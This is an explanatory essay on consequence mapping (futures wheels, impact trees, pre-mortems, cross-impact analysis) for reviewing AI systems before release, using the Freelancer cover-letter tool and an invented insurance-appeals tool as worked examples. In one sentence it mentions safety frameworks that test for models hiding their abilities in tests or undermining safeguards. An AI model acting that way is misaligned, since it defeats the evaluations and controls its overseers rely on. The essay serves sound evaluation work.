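# Consequence mapping as a review step before AI systems are released

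## What do standard AI evaluations test, and what can they leave out?

Consequence mapping means writing down, before a decision, the effects it would have and what those effects would lead to in turn. The best-known forms are the futures wheel, the impact tree and the pre-mortem. A futures wheel sets consequences in rings around a change, an impact tree draws them as branches, and in a pre-mortem a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. In AI, consequence mapping fits naturally into pre-deployment review, where an organisation decides whether, when and on what terms to release a system. Developers already run many tests of the model itself during that review, so mapping is worth doing only if it reveals harms that the tests miss.

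One such harm appeared on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short remote jobs. On 19 April 2023 the company gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a cover letter to fit any job post. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed more than five million letters from the months around the launch. The tool worked by the ordinary measure, since access made workers' letters fit the job posts more closely, and it may have won them a few more callbacks. But Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found with data from the same site that employers had valued a well-fitted letter because it took effort, and effort helped predict whether the applicant would finish the job. Once a button could supply the fit, the correlation between fit and callbacks fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the button. Employers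 relied more on the platform's reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site, and Cui and colleagues suspect that this favours established workers over newcomers.

Letters lost much of their use as evidence, but it is less clear how much damage this did. Galdin and Silbert simulated an extreme case by removing letters altogether from a model of the market before language models. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real market, Cui and colleagues saw no change in overall hiring or wages in the months after the button was introduced. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, had also come out five weeks before the button, so it may account for some of the 52%.

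Inspecting the model could not have shown this, because each letter was fine on its own. A small trial would probably have been misleading, because when only one worker in a hundred has the button, employers have no reason to stop trusting letters, and the workers who have it get more callbacks.

### What the usual tests hold still

Standard evaluation means testing the model or the product itself. Most of it consists of benchmarks, red-teaming, dangerous-capability tests and limited user trials.

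A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The position paper *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes most benchmarks for generative AI as collections of unconnected questions and answers, often graded by another language model. The score measures how often the output is, for example, accurate or toxic. The test has no user with a purpose, nobody acts on the answers, and the world does not change between questions. Benchmarks are well suited to comparing two models because only the model varies.

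In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, for instance by leaking private data or writing what its rules forbid. Because the attacker can adapt over a long conversation, red-teaming finds failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. It provides good evidence that a failure can happen, but poor evidence of how often it will happen in ordinary use. Attackers also have different incentives from the users they imitate, such as a freelancer competing with fifty other bidders for a small contract.

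Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could substantially help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers add safeguards when the results pass a set threshold. In a literature review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have, and so understate what it can do. A capability threshold also covers only part of the risk, because it leaves out how many people would want to misuse the model and how well their targets could defend themselves. American aviation regulators, by contrast, limit the harm itself, allowing faults that would prevent continued safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

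Limited user trials put the product in front of real people. Some last minutes and compare two versions of a feature, while others run for weeks. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), a recent example of the longer kind, describes a test environment that follows the same panel of people through repeated tasks. This lets both users and time vary. Time matters because some harms build up over many conversations. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the psychological harm that some people suffer from relying heavily on chatbots. No single output causes it, so a benchmark would miss it, but a long enough trial might detect it. The scale of a trial is still fixed, however, and it has too few participants for employers, schools or competitors to change their behaviour in response. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues concede that even feedback from thousands of people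 does not automatically add up to findings about the workforce or democracy.

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond to the results. Ziosi and colleagues find that many of these frameworks concentrate on capabilities and on propensities, which are a model's tendencies, such as hiding its abilities in tests or undermining safeguards. The frameworks give less systematic attention to deployment context, meaning who has access to the model, through which product, and with which tools attached. This is a judgement Ziosi and colleagues made from reading the documents, citing Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 versions as examples, and they don't report a count. It is consistent with how the tests work, since a developer can measure a capability internally before anyone outside uses the model.

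### Orders of consequence

A first-order consequence is a direct effect of the release, a second-order consequence is an effect of that effect, and a third-order consequence is an effect of the second-order one. At Freelancer, workers sent better-fitted letters (first order) and employers stopped relying on letters (second order). Cui and colleagues suspect that newcomers without a reputation score may then have had a harder time getting noticed (third order). *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) similarly defines second-order risks as those that stem from the consequences of first-order risks.

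The chain of consequences can run through people who never chose to use the product. The developers of curl, an open-source tool and software library, used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* describes how people sent in so many AI-generated reports of nonexistent flaws that they swamped the small security team. The team ended the payments at the end of January 2026, for honest finders too. A test of any one report would have shown, at worst, a factual error, but the harm came from the number of reports.

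Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues define the orders differently in *Reality Check*. They call the system's immediate output the first-order effect, longer-term impacts second-order, and broad changes in society third-order. This combines causal order, time and breadth, which don't always match in practice. For example, employers' loss of faith in cover letters was a second-order consequence by causal order, but it appeared within a month of the launch.

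Order is also separate from severity. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes the misuse of AI to make biological or chemical weapons as a first-order risk because the path from misuse to mass casualties is direct. Chin's example of a second-order risk is political instability that follows from mass unemployment, which is itself a first-order effect of automation. Harm to a bystander can also be first-order, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian.

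Chin also writes that discussions of AI risk often neglect second-order effects. Chin's only citation for this is Tan and colleagues' framework, so the claim counts as an informed impression. Two surveys of actual evaluations provide firmer evidence, though neither measures quite what Chin describes.

For *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) collected the evaluations of social and ethical harm that they could find up to October 2023. They sorted them by whether they examined a system's capabilities, people's interaction with it, or its impact on wider systems such as the economy. For misinformation, a capability test can show that a model makes false statements, and an interaction study can show that people believe them. Whether the public ends up distrusting all news is a question of systemic impact. They found few evaluations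 of either interaction or systemic impact. They also note that some harms are too small to detect in any one user and become visible only across a population.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a survey now three years old, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models on how fully they covered matters such as bias, privacy and energy use. On a scale of 0 to 3, the developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The comparison probably favors the outside evaluators, because a search for studies of bias will find studies that cover bias in detail, while a developer's report scores zero on any subject it omits. Even so, the developers' own score is low. These were also the easier subjects, since a developer can often assess them without knowing how anyone will use the model. The survey excluded effects on trust, inequality and work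 because those depend on deployment.

### Why not release and watch?

If developers wait until after release to see a system's second-order consequences, instead of trying to predict them, the system may by then be hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to say which changes it needs. By the time the effects are clear, firms and customers have come to rely on the technology and formed habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

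A company can withdraw a hosted model overnight, and sometimes that solves the problem. But removing Freelancer's AI cover-letter button would not have restored employers' trust in cover letters, because applicants could get much the same help from GPT-4 for $20 a month.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for frontier models. Developers often assess the models early, but many of the serious harms emerge only after other companies have built the models into applications and deployed them at scale. For that early period, Weidinger and colleagues suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies. A consequence map is an organised attempt at such a forecast. But if effects can't be known that early, a map is guesswork. Mapping is useful only if people who look carefully can foresee some second-order consequences, and it takes evidence to show how many they can foresee.

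### What it means to catch a harm

A map catches a harm if somebody wrote it down before the release, specifically enough that events could prove the entry wrong. The map adds to standard evaluation only if the tests had not already found that harm.

Suppose a team at Freelancer had drawn a map with 20 entries for its button (the numbers here are invented). Two years later, a reviewer counts eight harms that occurred, and six of them each match a different entry. The *hit rate* is the share of actual harms that the map had named, which is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The *false-alarm share* is the share of named harms that did not occur, which is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Either number is easy to improve on its own. A team could raise its hit rate by listing four hundred harms, or lower its false-alarm share by listing only one that is nearly certain.

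Vague entries can improve both the hit rate and the false-alarm share. Suppose the two harms missing from the map were a leak of applicants' data and employers no longer relying on letters. If "loss of trust" replaced one of the fourteen failed entries, it would match both harms, because workers would trust the platform less and employers would trust letters less. The hit rate would rise to 8 out of 8 and the false-alarm share would drop to 13 out of 20, or 65%, but the company would have learned nothing it could act on. By contrast, an entry such as "within six months, the fit between letter and job post will predict callbacks half as well as it does today" could have turned out false, and Freelancer could have checked it every week. Any published hit rate therefore depends on how strictly the scorer matched entries to events.

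A review can overcount false alarms. If the company reads the map and fixes a problem, the harm never occurs and the entry counts as a failure, even though the map helped prevent the harm. And if a team gave a harm a one-in-ten chance of occurring, its absence doesn't show that the team was wrong.

Harms can get past a review in different ways, and a map does not help equally with all of them. A harm is *unforeseen* if nobody named it, *untested* if somebody named it but nobody checked for it, and *overruled* if somebody flagged it but the people in charge decided that other things mattered more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards against AI catastrophe might fail, makes a similar distinction for dangerous capabilities: testers may not detect one, people may misunderstand what it means, or other priorities may override an accurate result.

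Mapping is most directly useful for unforeseen harms. For untested harms, it can supply a list of things to check, but someone still has to check them. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues work through the example of a school whose staff worry that teachers and pupils will rely too heavily on a chatbot. Evaluators have to turn that worry into behaviour they can observe, such as people leaving decisions to the chatbot, and then design scenarios that would reveal it. A map can do little about overruled harms beyond recording them, unless the law or the company's own rules make release depend on what the map contains.

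The cover letters could belong to any of these groups, because Cui and colleagues' data on applications and callbacks don't show what anyone at Freelancer foresaw or discussed before the launch. Michael Spence's 1973 theory of job-market signalling, on which Galdin and Silbert build, holds that a signal is informative only while sending it takes able people less time, effort or money than it takes others. An economist could have used this theory in early 2023 to predict that cover letters would become useless once they took no effort to write, although the prediction is much easier to make now that the outcome is known.

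## How are a futures wheel, an impact tree and a pre-mortem carried out?

Most product teams need a procedure to foresee consequences like the fate of cover letters, though an economist who knew signalling theory might have done so without one. Teams use the futures wheel to collect as many consequences as possible, the impact tree to rank them, and the pre-mortem to trace an imagined failure back to its causes.

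Suppose a company is about to release a free AI tool that drafts appeals against refused health-insurance claims. The letters are accurate and well argued, so the tool does well in standard evaluation. Any trouble will come from how insurers respond to the letters. If many more patients appeal, insurers may automate their replies, and patients without the tool may wait longer for an answer.

### Drawing the wheel

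Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes the basic version, in which a group starts by writing a trend, event or possible decision in the middle of a sheet of paper. The leader asks what necessarily goes with it and writes each answer at the end of a short spoke. Once this first ring is complete, the leader tells the group to forget the item in the middle and give the most likely effects of each entry in the ring. Those answers form the second ring, and repeating the question can produce a third.

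Glenn says that groups originally looked for things that go together with the change, without claiming that the change caused them. Leaders now usually ask for likely impacts, "as if we can really ascertain the causal relations."

Bengston (2015), in *The Futures Wheel*, gives stricter instructions, written for people who manage forests and other natural resources. The organisers first describe the change in a page or less. They then recruit a group of four to six people who don't all think alike, or several such groups if they want robust results. The facilitator keeps asking, "If this occurs, then what might happen next?", and makes sure that every first-ring entry follows from the change with no other event in between. The group finishes each ring before it starts the next, because following one chain to its end encourages narrow, linear thinking. Most groups stop at the third ring because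 the links beyond it become too tenuous. The sheet is already crowded by then, with 5 first-order, 26 second-order and 122 third-order consequences in a wheel on the ageing of forests in the northern United States.

The group also needs a rule for what may go on the wheel. Glenn describes a quick way, in which people call out consequences and edit them afterwards, and a slow way, Peter Wagschal's 1981 "rule of unanimity", in which an entry goes on only if everybody finds it plausible. Wagschal thought that without this rule a group would soon reach conclusions too speculative to be worth anything. Bengston prefers to let in even remote possibilities. For a release review Bengston's approach looks safer, because unanimity lets anyone block an entry that only a specialist would recognise as plausible. If only one member of the insurance team has worked in a claims department, the others may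 find that person's best entry far-fetched. The team could write it down anyway and note who doubted it.

In the middle of the insurance team's wheel is "we release the appeals tool free to anyone with a refused claim". The group puts four entries in the first ring:

- patients file many more appeals
- some patients win treatment they would have given up on
- patients upload their medical records to the company
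- doctors get more requests for supporting letters

The next step is to find three consequences of each of the first four entries. More appeals could lead insurers to automate their replies, create a backlog for their appeals staff, and bring regulators more complaints. Each of these 12 entries then gets two consequences. If insurers automate, their software will easily handle the tool's uniform letters, but appeals made by phone or in handwriting will go to a much smaller staff, so those patients will wait longer. Patients with unusual illnesses may also get replies that ignore the details of their case. The full wheel has 4 + 12 + 24 = 40 entries.

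Vague entries make a map hard to score. *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, a guide from the United Nations Development Programme, warns against verbs like "affects" and "impacts" because a vague entry leads to even vaguer ones in the next ring. Instead of "the tool affects waiting times", the team could write "within a year, the typical wait for an answer to a handwritten appeal doubles from 30 days to 60". The guide also asks for at least one good and one bad consequence in every ring, and it lets contradictory entries stand because they show where the group is unsure.

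### Putting probabilities on the branches

A finished wheel doesn't show which of its 40 entries deserve attention, so in some versions the group scores each one for likelihood and desirability. An impact tree goes further and assigns a probability to each link.

In *Generating Social Impact Scenarios* (1972), Martin Jones of the American research organisation MITRE drew an early impact tree, though without using that name. It started from a rise in the compulsory retirement age of federal civil servants from 70 to 75. Its 11 links led to effects such as better morale among older people, more competition for jobs, and pressure to redesign equipment (buses might need a lower step). Each link had a label such as (.9, +, M, 1–12), which means a 90% chance of a moderate increase within 12 months of the preceding event. Jones saw this explicitness as useful because a colleague could dispute one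 entry without having to accept or reject the whole diagram.

To turn its wheel into a tree, the insurance team goes along each branch and estimates how likely each consequence is if the one before it has happened. The chain that ends in longer waits might look like this:

| Consequence | Probability, given the step before | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Patients file many more appeals | 0.8 | 0.80 |
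| Insurers automate their replies | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Patients without the tool wait longer | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Multiplying down the middle column gives the last column: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. The 0.3 is the team's estimate of the probability that waits will lengthen if appeals have risen and insurers have already automated, not the probability that they will lengthen overall.

The team can now rank consequences by multiplying the probability of each by its harm, measured here as the number of patients affected. If longer waits have a probability of 0.12 and would affect 50,000 patients, the expected number affected is 0.12 × 50,000 = 6,000. If another branch ends, with probability 0.4, in doctors charging 5,000 patients for supporting letters, the expected number is 0.4 × 5,000 = 2,000. Longer waits therefore rank higher, even though they are less likely. This measure is crude because it treats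 a delayed operation and a fee as equally harmful. A delayed operation is much worse, so a better measure would widen the gap.

### What engineers do differently

Impact trees resemble the event trees that safety engineers use. The best-known early event trees come from a study of reactor accidents for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) describes the method. The analysts adapted the decision trees that businesses used for choices under uncertainty. They began with an initial fault, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and listed the safety functions that should respond, in rough order of time: shutting down the reactor, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, removing heat, and keeping the building sealed. The tree splits into success and failure at each function, so five functions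 give 2⁵ = 32 possible accidents.

Many of the 32 sequences make no physical sense. If the emergency cooling fails at the start, the core melts, and it no longer matters whether the later stage of cooling works. In one worked example, the analysts cut the 32 sequences to 12 by removing branches like this before they estimated any probabilities. They also accounted for failures with a common cause. One control system started both heat removal and radioactivity removal, so if one failed, the other was more likely to fail too. The analysts therefore gave the same failure different probabilities on different branches.

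An impact tree differs from an event tree in two ways that affect how far anyone should trust it. First, exactly one path through an event tree happens, so the probabilities of the paths add up to 1, whereas all 40 entries on an impact tree could happen, or none. Second, an impact tree relies more on judgement, because no physical law determines how an insurer will respond to a large number of letters. Ragheb (2013), in *Event Tree Analysis*, makes a similar distinction between a reactor tree, whose elements are physical parts of the plant that obey known laws, and a decision tree, which depends mainly on the analyst's judgement.

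Probability estimates caused trouble even for pumps and valves. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the reactor team had limited data, yet the team's executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with far more confidence than the data allowed. Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that the Commission disavowed the summary. The insurance team's figures are much less certain. If each of its three estimates could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the chance of longer waits by this route is between 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.22. That is good enough for a rough ranking, but the team shouldn't quote 12% as a finding.

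### Should the team cut the unlikely branches?

Dropping improbable entries would make the list of forty easier to discuss, but it could also remove consequences that will occur. Suppose for simplicity that all the chains on the map have the same three probabilities, so that each of the 24 outer entries has a 12% chance. The team should then expect about 2.9 of them to occur (24 × 0.12 = 2.88), because expected counts add whether or not the entries are independent.

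The chance that at least one occurs is another matter. If the 24 entries were independent, it would be 1 − 0.88²⁴, which is about 95%. But branches with a shared parent are not independent. If appeals don't rise, all six outer entries on that branch disappear together. Suppose that shared parents are the only connection between entries:

- A second-order entry leads to no outer consequence with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.745, since either it doesn't happen or it happens and both its consequences fail to.
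- A first-order entry leads to none with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.745³ ≈ 0.53.
- All four first-order entries lead to none with probability 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08.

That leaves about a 92% chance of at least one. A stronger connection lowers that chance further. If all four first-order consequences depend on whether the tool becomes popular, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one outer consequence is only about 78%. The expected number is still 2.9, but it is now more likely that none of the harms happens and also more likely that a whole group of them happens together.

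A rule such as "drop anything below 20%" would therefore delete the entire outer ring, because each consequence there is unlikely, even though the team should expect two or three of them to happen. The reactor analysts used a better rule. They left out a sequence only if it was much less probable than other sequences with the same consequences, since omitting it would then barely change the total risk. Under that rule, longer waits stay on the insurance map unless a much more likely branch also leads to longer waits.

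Keeping the outer ring adds many false alarms. Even if every probability on the map is right, on average 21 of the 24 outer entries won't happen, a false-alarm share of 88%. For the whole map, the expected count is 3.2 + 4.8 + 2.9 = 10.9 events out of 40, a false-alarm share of about 73%. The outer ring is therefore closer to a list of things to watch or make less likely than to a list of predictions.

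Some workshops instead prune entries by how interesting they are. In the European Commission's *Futures Wheel*, a worksheet for policy teams, participants suggest impacts under five headings (social, technological, economic, environmental and political) and then keep the two most interesting under each. This saves time and is harmless in a session meant to stimulate ideas. In a release review, however, it would favour surprising entries over dull ones such as "doctors get more requests for supporting letters".

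### Starting from the failure

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the pre-mortem because people with doubts about a plan often keep quiet while the team is making it. As *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes it, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. The team treats this as fact for the rest of the exercise, so nobody has to argue that it could happen. Everyone spends a few minutes privately writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally leave out as impolitic. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager and avoiding repeats, until the leader has a complete list. Afterwards the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

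The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on Klein's 2003 book, allows about an hour for the whole exercise. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows a total and embarrassing disaster but not its cause, and the team has three minutes to write down possible reasons. The team deals with the two or three worst items straight away, holds another meeting about the others, and rereads the list every three or four months to check whether any of them has started to happen. McDermott (2023) attended a class that Klein taught in 2022, where participants also had to say what they themselves could do to prevent the failure.

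Participants write their lists privately because junior people can feel pressure in meetings. McDermott first encountered the pre-mortem as a new graduate, when Klein owned the company, and remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to prove worthy of being there. Because everyone else's list is on paper before the project manager speaks, it's harder for them to fall in line with the boss.

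In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, someone who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein believes that pre-mortems are better than ordinary risk reviews at bringing out concerns and ideas that people have held back, though Collins writes in *The premortem* that the academic literature on them is thin.

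At the insurance company, the leader might announce that a year has passed, the company has withdrawn the tool in disgrace, and the patients' groups that once praised it are campaigning against it. An engineer writes that the tool cited a treatment guideline that didn't exist. A salesperson writes that the company had promised investors a launch date and nobody dared to move it. The former claims handler writes that insurers bought software to answer the tool's letters, cut the staff who read everything else, and left people who appealed by phone waiting for months. On the wheel, the group reached the long waits only through two other entries, whereas in the pre-mortem one person writes down the whole chain at once.

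The claims handler would probably not have written that item if the leader had said only that the project had failed. Most product teams think of a failed project as one that loses money or doesn't work, but this tool could be a great commercial success while patients who had never heard of it waited longer. Before a release, the leader should therefore describe a failure in which the product sells well and the public is worse off. A pre-mortem more naturally brings out items like the engineer's and the salesperson's. The salesperson's would hardly appear on a futures wheel, because it's a cause of a bad release rather than a consequence of one.

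### Good stories, loops and missing branches

Each step of the insurance chain makes the next one easier to believe. Together the steps form a good story about insurers cutting costs, and that makes the chain seem more likely than it is. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people's judgements often break this rule when added detail makes the whole more typical or easier to picture. In one experiment, some forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that each group saw only one of the two statements,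 so the result can't be explained by forecasters taking the shorter one to mean a suspension *without* an invasion.

Groups using a futures wheel can easily forget that its later steps depend on uncertain earlier ones. UNDP tells groups to assume that each implication has happened and to build forward from there. This helps produce ideas, but by the third ring the group has taken two uncertain things for granted. Jones's 1972 paper has an extreme case, a nine-step chain from the introduction of man-made fabrics, through falling cotton sales, lost farm jobs in the South and migration to northern cities, to the election of Black officials there. Jones was listing things that had already happened, though the list gives no evidence that each caused the next. Someone forecasting this chain in advance with 80% confidence in each link should have given it only about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of reaching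 the last step.

Writing a probability on every link helps keep a good story from making an outcome seem too likely, but it can also lead reviewers to underestimate an outcome that has more than one cause. The 12% covers only one route to longer waits. Waits might also lengthen because the insurers' appeals staff fall behind, with no automation involved. If there is a 10% chance of longer waits when the automation chain isn't completed, the total is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.10, or about 21%. A futures wheel can show the second route with a *cross-link*, an extra line from "appeals staff fall behind" to "patients without the tool wait longer". Glenn reproduces a wheel that the futurist David Snyder drew with the US National Security Agency, in which single, double and triple lines mark first-, second- and third-order links. One entry on it, a need for more money for software, follows from three others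 at different levels.

Trees also leave out feedback, because their branches only lead outward. Jones admitted that the 1972 diagram showed only one-way effects, and that a thorough one would show effects running in both directions. Glenn's example is a highway that attracts more drivers, whose congestion leads to more highways. The appeals tool could create a similar loop, with more appeals leading to more automated refusals, which send more patients to the tool and produce more appeals.

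A *causal loop diagram* shows these feedback loops as arrows. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two things it connects move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. In the appeals loop all the signs are plus, so the loop reinforces any change. But more appeals also mean longer waits, which discourage people from appealing. This second loop has one minus sign, and a loop with an odd number of minus signs counteracts change. The team needs data or a model to find out which loop is stronger, because the diagram doesn't show this.

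A missing first-ring entry is the hardest weakness to repair. On the insurance map, each first-order entry leads to 3 second-order and 6 third-order entries, so if nobody thinks of "patients file many more appeals", 10 of the 40 entries never appear, and more work on the outer rings won't recover them. In the 1970s, Glenn noticed that groups of economists tended to produce economic consequences and neglect others, so he devised a second version of the wheel in which the group must fill in consequences for a list of areas, such as politics, culture, education and the environment. Mixed groups help for the same reason. Bengston mentions that organisers sometimes write the first ring themselves to save time, which seems unwise because every group then inherits any gap in the organisers' thinking.

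### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-links and loops show that entries influence each other, and *cross-impact analysis* estimates how strongly. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the method in 1966, and its first use was in a game called *Future*. Each card described a possible event, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to see whether it happened. The back of the card listed how the event changed the chances of the others.

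The serious version, described in *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994), works much like the game. Experts list the events and give each a probability. For every pair they then answer, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" A computer converts the answers into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In Gordon's example, the occurrence of one event raises another's probability from 25% to 60%, which multiplies its odds by 4.5, from 0.33 to 1.5. The computer picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the odds of all the others, and repeats this until it has decided every event. After many such runs, an event's new probability is the share of runs in which it happened.

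The questions can also expose contradictions in the experts' views. Suppose the insurance team gives automation a 40% chance and longer waits a 21% chance. Somebody then says that if insurers automated, there would be a 70% chance of longer waits. These estimates are inconsistent, because 0.4 × 0.7 is 28%, more than the 21% the team gave for longer waits from all causes. The highest figure consistent with the other two is 0.21 ÷ 0.40, or 52.5%, so the team has to change one of its three numbers. Gordon thinks this kind of learning is one of the main benefits of the method.

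Cross-impact analysis is slow. With *n* events there are *n*² − *n* questions to answer, or 1,560 for the 40 entries on the insurance map. At that size, Gordon writes, "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." A team could choose the ten most important entries and answer 90 questions, but the method would still handle only pairs and miss effects that need three events together. Gordon also concedes that nobody has proved the experts' conditional estimates to be more accurate than their original ones. Any influence that isn't on the list of events has no effect on the result, so if the claims handler missed the workshop, the analysis would leave out any harm that only the claims handler foresaw.

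## Do pre-mortems find problems that ordinary review misses?

Pre-mortems make people less confident in a plan, and they often produce a longer list of reasons it could fail. Several experiments support both claims. But a list that includes the failures that later happen is more useful to a team about to release a product than a long one. Researchers have compared pre-mortem lists with the record of a real project in only one experiment, which was about a torpedo fuse.

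### Where the 30% comes from

The figure people quote most often in favour of pre-mortems is 30%, from research published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They studied prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. According to Collins, people who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

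In 2007, Klein cited research by Mitchell and colleagues as evidence that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." But they had counted the reasons people gave without measuring how many were correct.

The difference matters for a release review because a longer list may not contain more real failures. In an invented example, a team using its ordinary method lists 10 ways for a product to fail, and 4 of them happen. With a pre-mortem, it lists 13. If the three extra reasons are as good as the first ten, the team will name 5.2 real failures on average, and Klein's version is right. But if people think of the most likely reasons first, the extra three may all be far-fetched. The team would then still name only 4 real failures, and its share of false alarms would rise from 60% (6 of 10) to 69% (9 of 13). If the extra reasons are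 awkward ones that people normally keep to themselves, the result could be better than Klein's version. The 1989 finding is compatible with all three possibilities.

Other writers have repeated the stronger claim. The Energy Facility Contractors Group, whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, recommended pre-mortems in 2017. Its *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* tells project teams that studies have shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) gives the same 30% figure to people who build AI systems, citing both Klein and the 1989 paper.

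Even the gain in quantity depends on what the pre-mortem is compared with. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with asking people to imagine the worst case. The pre-mortem produced more reasons for failure when 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, but not when 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a team with an hour to spare might benefit from trying both.

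### Does lower confidence mean better judgement?

In *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, Koellinger and Treffers (2015) reviewed the known remedies for overconfidence and found no empirical evidence that the pre-mortem worked. They missed at least one experiment, published in the proceedings of a crisis management conference. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The experiment had five conditions, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. By Collins's account, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list.

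Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. Telling students that a plan has failed, and asking them to explain why, might lower their confidence in a good plan as much as in a bad one. A better test would use two plans, one with a serious flaw that the researchers know about, to see whether the pre-mortem lowers confidence more in the flawed one.

Once the students had written down solutions to the problems they had found, their confidence rose again, and it rose most in the pre-mortem group. This is partly to be expected, since that group's confidence had fallen further and had more room to recover. The recovery is welcome if the solutions work, but if they don't, a release team could leave the meeting almost as confident as it was at the start, with a document showing that it had considered the risks.

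The drop in confidence does seem real. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a much smaller plan, in which a university responds to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded (a "promortem"), and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two, and the effect was large for a psychology experiment (an effect size of 0.81). Imagining success had no detectable effect on confidence compared with the unrelated task.

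In a second experiment, with 43 students, the researchers compared doing the pre-mortem alone with doing it in groups and found no significant difference in confidence. With so few students, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also suggest that the pre-mortem led to better idea generation, but they report only ratings of confidence and of how well the students understood the plan. They leave the quality of the reasons and solutions to later studies.

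### The torpedo fuse

*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) comes closest to a *backtest*, a trial of a forecasting method on a past case using only what people knew at the time. It uses a real weapons project in which engineers added a proximity fuse, which goes off near the target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The people in charge had missed some serious risks, the "black swans" of the title.

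The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then got the same description of the fuse project and 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored the lists without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as a "quality risk" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The panel also checked which teams had named the risks that the real project missed.

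Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams did better on both counts and proposed more effective changes to the plan. This is much better evidence than a fall in confidence, because the participants were professionals, they were randomly assigned to a method, and part of the scoring depended on what had gone wrong.

Every team faced the same handful of historical risks, so the experiment shows only that pre-mortems helped people find what was wrong with this torpedo. The sample is also small, because the lists came from teams rather than individuals. In teams of four to six, 101 people make between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly 8 to 13 for each method. A few teams with an unusually well-informed member could explain much of the difference. An engineer who knew some naval history might also have remembered the answer instead of foreseeing it, although random assignment should have spread such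 people across both methods.

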